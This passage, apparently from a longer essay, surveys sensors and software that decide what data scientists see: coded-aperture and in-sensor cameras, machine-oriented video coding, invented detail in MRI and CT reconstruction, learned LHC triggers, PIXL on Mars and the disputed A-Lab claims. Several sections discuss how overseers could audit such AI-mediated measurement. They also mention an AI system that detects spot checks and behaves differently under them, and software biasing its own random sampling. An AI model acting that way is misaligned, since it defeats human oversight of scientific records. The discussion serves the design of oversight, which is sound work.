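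Their prototype therefore changes A for every frame, using a programmable modulator at the camera's aperture that applies a random, smooth pattern. The camera encrypts the pattern's settings and withholds them by default. The team captured 2,578 face images with it. Reconstructions made with the right settings scored 27.8 decibels for closeness to the original, while four methods that had to guess the pattern scored about 11 to 15. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, face-verification software scored 0.91 on the authorized reconstructions and 0.67 on pictures that a trained attack recovered without the settings. The 0.67 covers only the pictures in which a detector could find a face. Whoever holds the settings can decide which frames become readable, and in this design that could equally be an overseer or the AI system.

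Other sensors form an ordinary picture but do not output it. *Hardware-Aware Learned Representation Compression for Distributed In-Sensor Vision* (2026) sorts such devices by where they compute: next to the sensor, at the edge of the sensor chip, or inside the pixels. Several influential prototypes have handled only small test images such as handwritten digits, but commercial chips do more. Sony's IMX500, a 12.3-megapixel image sensor, has a neural-network processor built into the same stack of silicon. *Exploiting In-Sensor Computing for Energy-Efficient Earth Observation* (2026) tested it with a small Raspberry Pi computer standing in for a satellite's onboard computer. The network ran entirely on the sensor, and the computer received only its classifications, not the picture that a person could have read.

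A sensor that computes inside its pixels may not output a picture at all. *Electrically Reconfigurable Intelligent Optoelectronics in 2-D van der Waals Materials* (2025) describes an earlier sensor in which the pixels' sensitivities to light encode the trained weights of a neural network, so the device senses light and computes with it in the same step.

A sensor can make fast decisions and still show people the full picture. In *Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference* (2026), a small circuit reads the camera's pins and outputs a decision of a few bytes, while a parallel path displays the full picture. Each frame has 640 × 480 pixels at two bytes each, or 614,400 bytes, and the circuit shrinks it to an 80 × 60 grey image for its network. A person watching the display sees more detail than the network receives and can catch some of its mistakes.

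No such display is possible with the camera in Klotz and Nayar (2025), *Minimalist Vision with Freeform Pixels*, because it never forms an image. Each of its "pixels" is a single light detector behind a printed mask 16 millimetres square. The detector adds up all the light that gets through:

p = ∬ I(x, y) M(x, y) dx dy,

where I is the brightness arriving from each direction and M, between 0 and 1, is the transparency of the mask at that point. This weighted sum is what one unit in a network's first layer computes, so Klotz and Nayar train the masks as that layer and then print them on transparency film with an inkjet printer.

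In a simulated test, four trained pixels counted up to ten bright patches of varying size, brightness and position, with a typical error of 0.71 patches. An ordinary camera with 1,024 pixels (32 × 32) did about as well. The physical prototype monitors a room with eight pixels: two to count people, two for each of two zones, and two to tell whether the door is open. It can run on the light that falls on it, and it tends to protect privacy because eight numbers do not contain enough detail to show a face.

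An overseer can hold up the printed masks, see which parts of the room each reading covers, and calibrate each detector with a lamp. The camera therefore does well on the tracing test. It fails the reading test because nobody can tell from eight brightness values whether the third person counted is actually a coat on a chair. Storing the raw data would not help, because only another sensor in the room could show whether the count was right.

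### Video coded for machines

Even cameras that take pictures may not send them. The Moving Picture Experts Group (MPEG), which develops international video standards, is finishing two formats for video that machines will analyse. *Emerging Standards for Machine-to-Machine Video Coding* (Eimon, Adzic and colleagues, 2025) explains how they work.

Video Coding for Machines (VCM) still transmits pictures. The encoder drops frames that seem to add nothing new, lowers the resolution where it can, removes background and reduces the precision of brightness values. The receiver reverses these steps as far as possible, and a learned network fills in the dropped frames. A person can watch the result, but some frames may show moments missing from the camera's record. The format signals which frames the encoder skipped, so a player could label the synthetic ones.

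Feature Coding for Machines (FCM) splits a neural network in two and runs the first part on the camera. That part produces a feature tensor, a large block of numbers that represent patterns the network has learned to detect, and FCM transmits this instead of a picture. The encoder shrinks the tensor, discards its less important channels, arranges the remainder as a flat frame and compresses that frame with an ordinary video codec. The receiver restores the tensor, filling each missing channel with an average value, and runs the second part of the network. Eimon and colleagues consider it good for privacy that the features "no longer resemble raw images". According to *Machines Serve Human* (2025), FCM's design prevents it from recovering image details for human viewing.

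In one object-tracking test, FCM reached an accuracy of 50.7 at 406 kilobits per second, while ordinary video needed 9,961 for a comparable score. On a set of videos for object detection, FCM used 90% to 95% less data than ordinary video at similar accuracy. On the same videos, VCM scored about 51 at more than 4,100 kilobits per second, while FCM scored about 62 at less than half that rate.

MPEG moved VCM to Final Draft International Standard, the last draft before publication, at its 156th meeting in the second half of 2026, according to SIGMM Records' *MPEG Column*. FCM reached the preceding stage, Draft International Standard. A companion ISO/IEC technical report (2026) on adapting ordinary video coding to machine analysis is already in force.

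The column also lists open questions, using drones that inspect wind turbines as its example. These include whether engineers can verify a suspected defect from selected clips of VCM video, and whether operators can upgrade the model on the ground without replacing the feature extractors on the drones. The second question matters for archives too, because a stored feature tensor, unlike a stored picture, becomes unreadable when the software changes unless someone has kept a compatible second half of the network.

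Standards designed for machines can also preserve the original signal. In July 2026, MPEG completed a format for waveforms such as heart, brain and seismic recordings. Its lossless mode lets a person or a new program reanalyze the exact data the recorder stored.

### Why reconstruction can invent content

Raw data can be complete even if people can't read it. A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner records the strength of different spatial frequencies rather than a picture of the body. A fixed formula, the inverse Fourier transform, turns a full set of these readings into a picture, and anyone who knows the formula can repeat the calculation. The formula is not enough when the scanner takes fewer readings than a full picture requires, as it does when hospitals speed up scans.

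Take a picture of three pixels and a sensor that takes two readings:

y₁ = x₁ + x₂ = 5

y₂ = x₂ + x₃ = 7

The pictures (2, 3, 4) and (3, 2, 5) both fit the two readings exactly. So does (2 + t, 3 − t, 4 + t) for any t, because adding t to the outer pixels and subtracting it from the middle one leaves both sums unchanged. These changes form the null space of A. Since brightness cannot be negative, t can range from −2 to 3, so the middle pixel can have any value from 0 to 5.

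A reconstruction program has to pick one of these pictures, though all of them fit the readings. A traditional rule might take the solution with the smallest sum of squares, which is (1, 4, 3). A network trained on pictures with dark centres might return (3, 2, 5). If the true picture is (2, 3, 4), both answers are wrong, yet both have a residual of exactly zero. The residual measures only how well an answer agrees with the readings, so here it can't be used to check the middle pixel.

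In a real sensor, noise can hide part of the information about a scene. Lian and colleagues divide a scene into independent patterns, called modes, which the optics transmit with different strengths. A mode carries at most ½ log₂(1 + r) bits, where r is the ratio of its signal power to the noise power at the sensor. The limit is 2 bits when r = 15 but only about 0.007 bits when r = 0.01. In the second case, the program must supply nearly all of that mode from its training.

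People who use the result may not know what the model was trained on. Žliobaitė points out that computer scientists often develop medical imaging models, and that clinicians adopt them without full access to the training data or systematic knowledge of where the models fail. A network that outputs only a label also fills gaps in the data from its training, but it produces no image that anyone could check.

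### Invented and missing detail in medical scans

The most detailed recent counts come from staff of the US Food and Drug Administration. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (Kc, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses "hallucination" for both false structures that a program adds and real ones that it removes. The method, sFRC, divides a restored image into small patches and compares each with the same patch of a reference image made from full data. It flags a patch if the two stop agreeing at too coarse a level of detail. The team sets this threshold using errors already identified by experts or through imaging theory.

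In one experiment, the team trained a network on images from six patients to restore computed tomography (CT) images shrunk by a factor of four. They tested it on 188 images from a seventh patient, which gave 12,032 patches. When the test images had the same smooth processing as the training images, sFRC flagged 451 patches, or 3.7%. With sharper processing, which the network had not seen, it flagged 787, or 6.5%. In one place, a single loop of bowel had become two. In another, fat appeared as air. Radiologists are trained to look for air because even a little in the wrong place can matter.

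A more advanced network scored better on standard measures of image quality, but sFRC flagged more of its patches (502 and 901). Kc and colleagues note that some of the increase may be false alarms. Even so, a buyer comparing the two networks by these scores would not have learned that either invents anatomy.

Plain interpolation, which uses no learning, had 37% to 39% of its patches flagged, so the networks restored far more of the image correctly. But interpolation mostly produces blur, which a radiologist can recognize as missing detail, while a second loop of bowel looks like anatomy.

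The MRI experiment separates the effect of missing data from the effect of the network. The team simulated faster scans by leaving out some of the readings from four children's brain images. These images gave 196 patches.

| Readings used | Reconstruction | Patches flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all | Fixed formula | 2 (1%) |
| Half | Fixed formula | 22 (11%) |
| A third | Fixed formula | 60 (31%) |
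| A third | Neural network | 43 (22%) |
| A third | Classical method with a hand-written rule | 42 (21%) |

The network and the classical method did about equally well, and neither came close to the full scan. Kc and colleagues connect this to the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory by which processing y cannot add information about x. The sample is small, though, and the network was trained on adult brains, so its rate on adults might be lower. A medical officer who reviewed the flagged MRI patches with the team found anomalies in the overwhelming majority of them.

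Knowledge of physics can reduce the guesswork. *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (2025) warns that invented or lost tissue features become more likely as scans collect less data, and recommends combining learned methods with physical models of the signal. Kc and colleagues tested one method of this kind on CT scans made from only 36 X-ray views. When they required accuracy only in the coarsest third of the detail, sFRC flagged nothing. When they required it in about half of the detail, sFRC flagged several regions, and a medical officer confirmed errors that included a smoothed bowel wall and false dark bands.

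In the 2020 fastMRI challenge, a competition to reconstruct MRI scans, some entries added false brain structures. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) reprints two earlier cases in which software added a fold to a brain image and erased the evidence of a torn meniscus from a knee scan. It also presents an algorithm that deliberately provokes such errors.

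The same ambiguity affects scientific instruments that take too few readings. Kc and colleagues suggest settings for electron microscopes and X-ray nanotomography, which resolve finer detail, but their counts come only from medical scans. Microscopists already use the calculation behind sFRC to estimate resolution, normally by comparing two separate scans of the same object. If one network reconstructs both scans, it may add the same false detail to each, and the agreement would then look like high resolution.

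### Remedies and their limits

**Storing raw data.** If a laboratory keeps the readings as well as the reconstruction, people can later apply a method that they understand or compare several. This works well for MRI because the physics behind A is public. Elsewhere, the stored readings are useless unless the laboratory also keeps a description of A, such as the settings for each of Lian and colleagues' frames. The small 640 × 480 camera described above, at 26.68 frames per second, would fill about 1.4 terabytes a day without compression, so most operators will discard some data. Storing the readings also cannot recover what the sensor never measured. In the three-pixel example, keeping the readings 5 and 7 would not reveal the middle pixel.

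**Showing what the data do not determine.** The readings in the example do not fix the value of any pixel, but subtracting the first reading from the second gives x₃ − x₁ = 2 for every value of t. An accurate display would show that difference as measured and the middle pixel as a range from 0 to 5. Kc and colleagues credit Bhadra and colleagues with a similar method for real scanners, which calculates the null space of A and maps the parts of a picture that a network filled in wrongly from its training.

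The calculation requires a full description of A, which users of commercial scanners may not have, and it may need an impractical amount of memory for large images. Someone must also choose a threshold for what counts as invented, and no universal rule exists. When Kc and colleagues compared these maps with sFRC, the two mostly agreed, but each missed errors that the other caught, and both missed some. The null space alone shows where an error could go undetected, but finding an actual error also takes a trusted reference image. If an AI system designed the sensor, the overseer should measure A with known test patterns rather than rely on the system's description of it.

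An overseer could switch the sensor to a conventional readout at random times and compare the ordinary picture with the software's output. Some hardware would allow this. A programmable modulator could apply a flat pattern and let the lens form a normal image, and a chip that computes on the sensor could send out a whole frame if its makers provided a way. Klotz and Nayar's camera, however, has no conventional mode.

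The ordinary picture and the coded reading are taken at different moments, so comparing them works only if the scene changes slowly or a second light path captures both at once. The software could also detect the switch, because a clear picture looks nothing like its usual input. If the system behaves differently when it receives one, the check reveals little about its other readings.

Lian and colleagues' camera suggests a way around both problems, although they built it for privacy. An overseer who held the settings could wait until the software had reported its results, then pick frames at random and decode them. The software could not have predicted which frames the overseer would choose, and each picture would come from the same reading the software had used. This works only if the optics preserve the information. The team therefore limits how far the modulator may spread the light,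 so that it hides a face without losing the details in the noise.

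## Software that decides which data are kept

If a network reconstructs a scan badly, anyone who has the raw data can try again with a better method, but nobody can analyze a reading that software has discarded. The remaining archive may look complete, and an overseer could check every item in it and still not know what is missing.

### Forty million events a second

When an instrument produces more data than people can store, software has to select which data to keep. The extreme case is the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva, which CERN switched off in June 2026 for an upgrade that will last until 2030. While it ran, bunches of protons crossed inside its detectors 40 million times a second. Physicists call everything that happens in one crossing an event. At ATLAS, one of the LHC's two largest experiments, an event contained about 60 proton collisions and filled about 1.5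 megabytes (Toffolin, *The ATLAS Trigger System*, 2026). Storing every event would have taken 60 terabytes a second.

A system called the trigger therefore chose which events to record. Its first stage was built in hardware and used only coarse data from the muon detectors and from the calorimeters, which measure energy. According to *The ATLAS Experiment at the CERN Large Hadron Collider* (2023), this stage had less than 2.5 microseconds for each decision, and up to 100 more crossings took place in that time. It passed on about 100,000 events a second. Software on about 60,000 processor cores then examined these events in full detail, typically for up to 300 milliseconds each, and stored about 3,000 a second, or one crossing in 13,000. The other large experiment, CMS, worked in much the same way. *Performance of heavy-flavour jet identification in the CMS high-level trigger* (2026) gives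 about 4 microseconds for the first stage at CMS, and notes that gaps in the beam reduced the average to about 30 million crossings a second.

People wrote most of the selection rules. A typical rule keeps any event whose jets (sprays of particles) carry more than a set amount of energy. Physicists can state exactly what such a rule does, but it keeps only the kinds of events somebody thought to look for.

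### Learned triggers

In 2024, CMS ran two triggers that select events without a description of what to look for. The CMS Collaboration's *Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment* (2026) describes them as the first of their kind at the LHC. Both are based on the autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it from them. After training on ordinary collisions, the network rebuilds ordinary events well and unusual ones badly, so the error can be used as an anomaly score. The trigger keeps events that score above a threshold.

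One of the two, AXOL1TL, works from a short list of particles and jets that the hardware has already identified. The other, CICADA, starts earlier, from 4,032 energy readings in the calorimeters. During the 2024 run, both saved time by skipping the step of rebuilding their input. AXOL1TL calculated its score from a compressed version of its input, and CICADA used a small network trained to predict a larger network's score. Each took 50 to 80 nanoseconds on a reconfigurable chip, a modern version of the kind Thompson used to evolve his tone detector.

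The two triggers selected more than four billion events in 2024. Almost 740 million of these, about 18%, passed no other first-stage rule and would otherwise have been discarded. They made up less than 1% of the first stage's total rate, according to *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (Vami, 2026). AXOL1TL was given no information about specific particles, yet the events it selected show clear peaks from two known ones, the J/ψ and the Z boson. In tests with simulated new particles, the 2025 version caught a larger share of them than a conventional jet-energy rule did, while selecting fewer events overall, according to *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation* (Giacalone, 2026). CMS has not yet searched the 740 million events, so it is not known whether they contain anything new.

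ATLAS followed with a trigger called GELATO. Near the end of the LHC's last run, it was passing only one event a second in hardware, where the target was 500, and one every ten seconds in software, where the target was 10 a second.

Which events count as unusual depends on the training data, the input and the design of the network. The CMS Collaboration acknowledges that its triggers tend to select busy, energetic events, most of which the older rules already keep. *DECADE* (2025) describes the same bias in existing anomaly triggers and proposes adjusting the threshold to give low-energy events a fair chance of being kept. Scores also shift when the beam or the detector changes, so operators have to monitor the networks and retrain them.

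Vami's account of a search in stored data shows how much the results can depend on the method. CMS applied five anomaly-detection methods to the same collisions from 2016 to 2018, and each selected the 1% of events it scored as most unusual. Three methods found their largest excess at masses of 2.3, 4.7 and 4.9 teraelectronvolts, while the other two found almost no excess. None of the excesses was significant. Physicists could compare the methods because the other 99% of the events were still on disk, whereas a trigger discards the events it rejects.

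So far, mistakes by learned triggers have done little harm, because they run alongside 141 conventional rules at CMS and can only add to what those rules select. If learned software replaced the rules, the experiment would fail to record the kinds of events the software misses. The CMS Collaboration expects much wider use of machine learning in triggers after the upgrade.

### A fault that nobody could repair afterwards

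CMS has already lost data to a much simpler fault. Radiation gradually clouded the crystals in one of its calorimeters and changed the shape of their pulses, so the timing calibration drifted. Physicists corrected the drift in stored data but not in the trigger, as *Performance of the CMS Level-1 trigger in proton-proton collisions* (2020) explains. In 2016 and 2017, the trigger therefore assigned a growing share of the energy near the beam to the crossing 25 nanoseconds before the correct one. If that energy was high enough, the trigger accepted the earlier event, which was usually uninteresting. A rule that protects the electronics from overload allows at most one event in any three consecutive crossings, so the detector could not record the interesting event that came next.

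The team realized this in early 2018 and corrected the timing. The missing events could not be recovered, but the overload rule let the team estimate how many there had been. After the trigger accepted an event, the rule blocked it for the next two crossings, so an event in the third crossing could not be lost to the trigger firing one crossing too soon. About 0.1% of recorded events had this protection. Their records still showed whether the trigger would have fired early, which gave the physicists the rate of the fault. The losses were uneven, so without a correction the remaining data would have been distorted as well as incomplete. In a search for Higgs bosons that decay into invisible particles, the correction was about 1% for pairs of jets with low combined mass and up to 20% for those with the highest.

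### Keeping some events at random

The protected events were useful because the fault did not affect which events were protected. An experiment can create such a sample on purpose by recording some events at random, whatever they contain. Physicists use these "zero-bias" data to see what ordinary collisions look like, how often each rule fires and what it rejects. CMS also trained its anomaly triggers on them.

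Keeping a random sample of events exposes a trigger's common mistakes but misses rare ones, and physicists built the collider largely to find rare events. At 40 million events a second, keeping 1 in 100,000 gives 400 a second. Suppose a faulty trigger rejects a type of event that makes up one in a million. That type occurs 40 times a second, so the sample will contain one about every 42 minutes. A type that makes up one in a trillion occurs about every seven hours, so the sample will contain one about every 80 years, by which time the trigger will have thrown away about 100,000 of them. Keeping ten times as many random events would shorten the wait to eight years, but it would produce 4,000 events a second, more than ATLAS stored in its main stream.

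ATLAS stretched its random sample by adding events that were more likely to be interesting, each kept with a known probability. Martin (2016), in *Resource usage and rate predictions in the ATLAS High Level Trigger*, describes a special run that recorded 300 extra events a second for an hour, about a million in all. Of these, 60 a second were purely random. The rest came from four groups of selection rules, from low-energy to high-energy. For each group j, the system kept one in pⱼ of the events that passed. An event's weight w then follows from

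1/w = 1 − (1 − r₁/p₁)(1 − r₂/p₂) … (1 − r₅/p₅),

where rⱼ is 1 if the event passed selection j and 0 if it did not. The right-hand side is the probability that at least one selection kept the event. If an event passed two selections, one that keeps 1 in 10 and one that keeps 1 in 1,000, this probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.999 = 0.1009. The event therefore counts as 9.9 events.

Adding up the weights shows roughly how many events a new rule would select, before anyone uses it. When ATLAS compared these predictions with the real rates of 957 selections, most agreed within the statistical error, which averaged 10% for the predictions. *Operation of the ATLAS trigger system in Run 2* (2020) reports that a few predictions were too low, partly because of which rules the team chose for the special run. The added events improve coverage only of rare types that pass one of those rules, so a rare type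 that nobody anticipated may still appear only in the purely random part.

ATLAS also saved events when its trigger software crashed or ran out of time, so that people could examine them later. This practice catches failures that the software detects, but it does not save events that the software wrongly rejects while running normally.

Experiments can also keep a little information about many more events. ATLAS stored some events as 4.5-kilobyte summaries, over 300 times smaller than the full records. CMS uses a similar method called scouting, which saves the identified particles but not the detector signals behind them, so nobody can redo the reconstruction later (*Probing light axion-like particles in vector boson fusion at CMS*, 2026). For the upgraded collider, CMS is developing a version that would stream selected first-stage data at the full 40 million crossings a second, according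 to *Probing new physics with dedicated data streams at CMS* (2026). This would give physicists at least a coarse description of events that the trigger rejects.

### Instruments that choose where to look longer

Time, power and contact with Earth are scarce on Mars. Software on earlier rovers picked out images of dust devils and found rocks to photograph, and on Curiosity it aimed an instrument. PIXL, an X-ray instrument on the arm of NASA's Perseverance rover, uses the chemical composition it detects to choose where to measure for longer. Lawson, Kizovski and colleagues write in *Adaptive Sampling with PIXL on the Mars Perseverance Rover* (2024) that they believe it is the first spacecraft instrument to do this on another planet.

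PIXL fires X-rays at a spot about a tenth of a millimetre wide and records the X-rays that the atoms emit, whose energies identify the elements. A common scan covers 5 × 7 millimetres in 2,337 points, with 10 seconds at each, and takes about ten hours. After each point, the software reduces the spectrum to 22 numbers, roughly one per element. It treats them as a vector ψ and compares their pattern with up to 32 rules, most of them vectors w of the same length. A rule fires if

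w · ψ / (|w| |ψ|) > β,

which means that the two vectors point in sufficiently similar directions. PIXL then measures the point for another 30 seconds. Four times the exposure doubles the ratio of signal to noise, because that ratio grows with the square root of time. A typical scan allows 45 of these long readings.

The team fitted most of the rules to earlier Mars data by machine learning, and people can read nearly all of them. In the chromium rule, for example, the largest of the 22 numbers is the one for chromium. Lawson and colleagues call the carbonate rule "somewhat inscrutable" because no single element stands out. The chromium rule caught 126 of 128 chromium-rich points (98.4%), while the carbonate rule caught 68 of 556 (12.2%). PIXL can't detect carbon directly. Scientists on Earth identify carbonates partly by comparing readings from its two detectors, but the onboard software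 adds those readings together.

The same shortcut caused false alarms for copper. Crystals in the rock can reflect X-rays by Bragg's law, as in the powder laboratory, and produce a peak that looks like copper's. Such peaks triggered most of the long copper readings. Scientists recognized the mistake because the peaks had very different heights in the two detectors.

On one rock, PIXL used up its 45 long readings by point 1,254 of 2,581. Simulations show that the zirconium rule would have correctly triggered long readings at points 1,277, 1,526 and 2,044, which got only the standard 10 seconds. The team could identify these points later because PIXL measures every point at least briefly. But the measurements there are less precise than long readings would have been, and the rover may never return to repeat them.

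### Correcting for the choice

Adaptive measurement overrepresents interesting places in the data. Suppose that 45 of PIXL's 2,337 points contain 10% chromium oxide and the others none, and that only those 45 get long readings. The true average is 0.19%. Someone who pools all the X-rays and divides by total exposure time will get 0.73%, nearly four times the true average. Giving each point equal weight removes this error.

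A subtler bias arises when noise helps decide which points are measured again. Some points trigger a second reading because noise made the first one high, so an average that includes the first reading will tend to be too high. Using only the second reading for those points avoids this. In the phosphate grains of one rock, the estimate for phosphorus oxide fell from 10.4% to 7.9% when the team added the long second readings. First readings that were high by chance may have contributed to the drop, but the long readings also changed how much each grain counted, and the two effects can't be separated using the published figures.

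Weights like those at ATLAS can correct many selection biases if the software logs each choice with its probability. For example, an AI system might keep every event it considers interesting and a random 1 in 1,000 of the rest. If its archive holds 500 interesting events and 200 others, the unweighted share of interesting events is 71%. Counting each of the 200 as 1,000 gives an estimated 200,000 others and lowers the share to about 0.25%.

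The correction works only if every type of event has some chance of being kept. A fixed threshold gives everything below it a probability of zero, and no weight can correct for that. Small probabilities also make estimates imprecise, since a single event kept with a probability of 1 in 100,000 stands for 100,000 events, with an uncertainty of about 100,000.

The log must contain the probability that applied when the software made each choice. PIXL's flight software doesn't report which rule triggered a long reading, so the team identified the rule by rerunning the rules in a simulation on Earth. This worked because the rules are fixed and the simulation reproduces the rover's choices exactly. It would be harder with software that changes its own criteria, such as the adaptive trigger proposed in *Towards a Self-Driving Trigger at the LHC* (2026). ATLAS stores every trigger configuration it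 has used to record data and when each one applied, and an adaptive system would need at least as complete a history. The random draw should also come from a source that the selecting software can't influence, or the logged probabilities may be wrong.

Some gaps in a record don't come from any logged choice. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* that whether a result goes missing can depend on how the experiment ran and how it turned out. For example, if a robot tends to drop brittle samples, the archive will contain too little data on them, even if the software perfectly logs what it chose to measure.

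## Automated laboratories that interpret their own measurements

PIXL's software chose where to measure for longer, but scientists on Earth interpreted the spectra. In an automated laboratory, robots carry out an experiment and measure the product, software interprets the measurement, and that interpretation determines the next experiment. A misreading puts a wrong entry in the record, and it can also make the laboratory abandon a good recipe or stop searching too early.

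The best-documented example is the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, which makes inorganic powders and identifies them by X-ray diffraction. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) described its first long run. Other chemists soon disputed the results, and the team published a correction in January 2026.

### Commanded, realized and observed conditions

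In their review of AI systems that run physical experiments, Xu and colleagues distinguish the conditions a laboratory commands from those it realizes and those it observes. One of the A-Lab's failures shows the difference. The recipe for a calcium chromium phosphate, CaCr₂P₂O₉, called for 0.66 phosphorus atoms per metal atom. Szymanski and colleagues report in their supplement that some of the phosphate evaporated in the furnace, and that the ratio was only 0.37 when they mapped the elements in the product. The diffraction pattern showed calcium phosphate and chromium oxide, but not how much phosphorus had escaped, because diffraction does not measure composition directly.

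Xu and colleagues organize their review around three questions and call a "yes" to each a kind of closure. Closure is operational if the experiment that took place was the intended one, epistemic if its result changed a belief or the choice of the next experiment, and evidential if the record supports the laboratory's claim.

Xu and colleagues warn that a single success score hides what an automated laboratory does well and what it does badly, since a spilled sample and a poorly chosen recipe both lower the score. A laboratory tuned to such a score may also work faster without producing better evidence.

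### How the A-Lab searches for a recipe

For each target compound, a model trained on published syntheses proposes up to five recipes, and another model suggests a temperature. Robots weigh and mix the ingredients, heat them for four hours, grind the product and scan it for eight minutes. If the software finds that the target makes up more than half of the product, the search ends. Otherwise a planning program called ARROWS³ works out which reactions took place and proposes new recipes.

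The loop worked well in the search for a calcium iron phosphate, CaFe₂P₂O₉. Four recipes heated to 1,100 °C gave glassy samples with little of the target. At 800 °C, the same ingredients formed two simpler phosphates. ARROWS³ looked up the calculated energies and found that turning these two into the target would release only 8 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom, too little to drive the reaction well. It therefore proposed two new combinations of ingredients.

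One of them followed the same unproductive route. The other produced peaks that matched no known compound, so the A-Lab raised the temperature. At 900 °C, it found an intermediate, CaFe₃P₃O₁₃, that would release 0.077 electronvolts per atom when it reacted with calcium oxide. At 1,000 °C, the target made up 75% of the product.

Each of these choices depended on the software's reading of a diffraction pattern. During the run, the A-Lab also recorded 88 reactions between pairs of substances, and it skips recipes whose outcome it can infer from them. This can remove up to 80% of the possible experiments for a target, but it also lets a misidentified product affect later searches.

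### Two learned models read each pattern

The A-Lab identified its products with a neural network and then checked the result by automated Rietveld refinement. Machine learning controlled both steps.

For each target, the team trained a new network on simulated patterns of compounds that contain the same elements. The training data included 200 versions of each compound's pattern, with distortions such as impurity peaks and the effects of crystal strain. To identify a sample, the software ran the network 100 times, each time with a random half of its connections switched off. It chose the compound that came up most often and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence.

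The software had no measured patterns for the targets, so the team simulated patterns from calculated crystal structures. Such calculations overestimate crystal volume, which shifts the peaks. Another set of networks reduced the average volume error on test structures from 4.02% to 1.78%. For a cubic crystal, the remaining error still moves a peak near 30 degrees by almost 0.2 degrees.

A second learned model then controlled the refinement. At each step, it used the measured and calculated patterns to choose which parameters to adjust or reset. The team trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for lowering a number called Rwp and penalizing it for crashing the refinement software or taking too many steps without progress.

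The training set consisted of eight patterns from separately made samples of one compound, Li₂MnO₃. The team tested the model on three mixtures of two known compounds, and it recovered the proportions reasonably well. The A-Lab used the same model on targets that together contained 33 elements. When it produced a poor fit, people took over the analysis.

### What Rwp measures

Rwp, the weighted profile residual, summarizes the gap between the measured and calculated patterns:

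Rwp = √[ Σ wᵢ (yᵢ − cᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ yᵢ² ].

Here yᵢ is the number of X-rays counted at angle i, cᵢ is the number the model predicts, and the weight wᵢ is usually 1/yᵢ, because larger counts have larger random errors. A lower value means a closer fit. *Fantastic Scientific Agents and How to Build Them* (Shin, Bridges and colleagues, 2026) gives 5% to 15% as typical for laboratory data.

Rwp can be misleading. In a made-up pattern with 9,000 points and 4 million total counts, an Rwp of 5% corresponds to a sum of 10,000 in the numerator, most of it random noise.

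Suppose a wrong model predicts a small peak that the sample does not have. The peak rises 50 counts above a background of 400 and covers 20 points, so it adds 20 × 50² / 400 = 125 to the sum and raises Rwp to 5.03%. A second model has every peak in the right place but makes the top of one strong peak 5% too low, which is 500 counts out of 10,000, across ten points. That adds 10 × 500² / 10,000 = 250 and raises Rwp to 5.06%, a worse score than the wrong model's.

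Someone looking at the plot would see the false peak at once and probably dismiss the slightly low one as a flaw in the assumed peak shape. Shin and colleagues therefore describe visual inspection of the plotted fit, rather than Rwp alone, as crystallographers' gold standard.

Extra background counts increase the denominator of Rwp, so a noisy sample can have a low Rwp even if the fit to its peaks is poor. Choosing a less symmetrical crystal structure can also lower Rwp, because the model has more adjustable parameters and will usually fit at least as well, whether or not the sample has that structure.

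### The claim of 41 new materials

The paper first appeared in November 2023 under the title *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. It reported that in 17 days the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets, a success rate of 71%.

But chemists at Princeton and University College London examined the 41 compounds, and two more that had needed human intervention, and concluded that none of the 43 was new (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*). By their count, the A-Lab had made three of its targets, or 5%, and other researchers had already reported all three.

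Their detailed tally covers the 36 compounds that the paper counted as full successes, meaning that the target was supposed to make up more than half of the product. They found at least one problem with 35 of them.

| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The fit is very poor, often with strong peaks missing | 18 |
| The structure used in the fit differs from the predicted one | 8 |
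| The data do not show the predicted arrangement of atoms, and a known compound has the same atoms mixed at random | 24 |
| The compound is the predicted one, but was already known | 3 |

The exception was CaFe₂P₂O₉, the phosphate from the search described above. Mineralogists reported it as a natural mineral, crocobelonite, in a paper published after the A-Lab team first submitted its own.

The most common problem concerns whether two similar metals in a crystal alternate in a regular pattern (order) or share the same positions at random (disorder). The A-Lab's targets came from the Materials Project, a database of calculated structures. It lists only ordered structures because its calculations cannot place half an atom of one metal and half of another in the same position. The team chose entries absent from a large database of measured crystals, so an ordered version of a known disordered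 compound could pass as a new material.

Leeman and colleagues explain how this happened with Mg₃NiO₄, which the A-Lab team made by regrinding and reheating the lab's sample by hand. The predicted crystal has magnesium and nickel in a regular arrangement, which should produce an extra peak near 21.1 degrees. The measured pattern has no such peak, so the metals were probably mixed at random.

The peak positions support the same interpretation. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide have the same structure, with repeating units 0.4214 and 0.4172 nanometres long. When the two mix, the length changes roughly in proportion to the nickel content. The sample's unit measured 0.4203 nanometres, which corresponds to about 26% nickel, close to the 25% in the recipe. The A-Lab had combined the elements in the right amounts, but the product belonged to a series of mixed oxides that chemists had studied for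 decades.

Sometimes the X-ray pattern could not have shown whether a compound was ordered or disordered. Tin and antimony scatter X-rays almost equally, so the ordered and disordered versions of one lead compound have nearly identical patterns. The disordered version is related to Naples yellow, a pigment known to the ancient Egyptians. For MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, the peak that would have proved the compound was ordered lies at 9.3 degrees, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10 degrees.

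The critics had weaker data than the A-Lab team because they reconstructed the measurements from published plots. They do not claim that their fits are definitive, and they did not refit all 43 patterns. Their strongest argument, which doesn't depend on those fits being right, is that anyone who claims a new material has to show that it explains the pattern better than known compounds do. The original paper had not shown this for most of the 43.

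### The 2026 correction

In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues respond to the doubts about both identification and novelty. They dropped one of the 41 successes originally reported, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because the training data had included it by mistake. They refitted the diffraction patterns by hand and concluded that the A-Lab had been right about 36 of the remaining 40, with the other four inconclusive. The corrected result is 36 of 57 targets, or 63%. Outside reviewers assessed the new analysis after publication.

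These 36 are a different group from the 36 in Leeman and colleagues' table. That group includes two compounds made with human help and leaves out seven that the paper had counted as partial successes.

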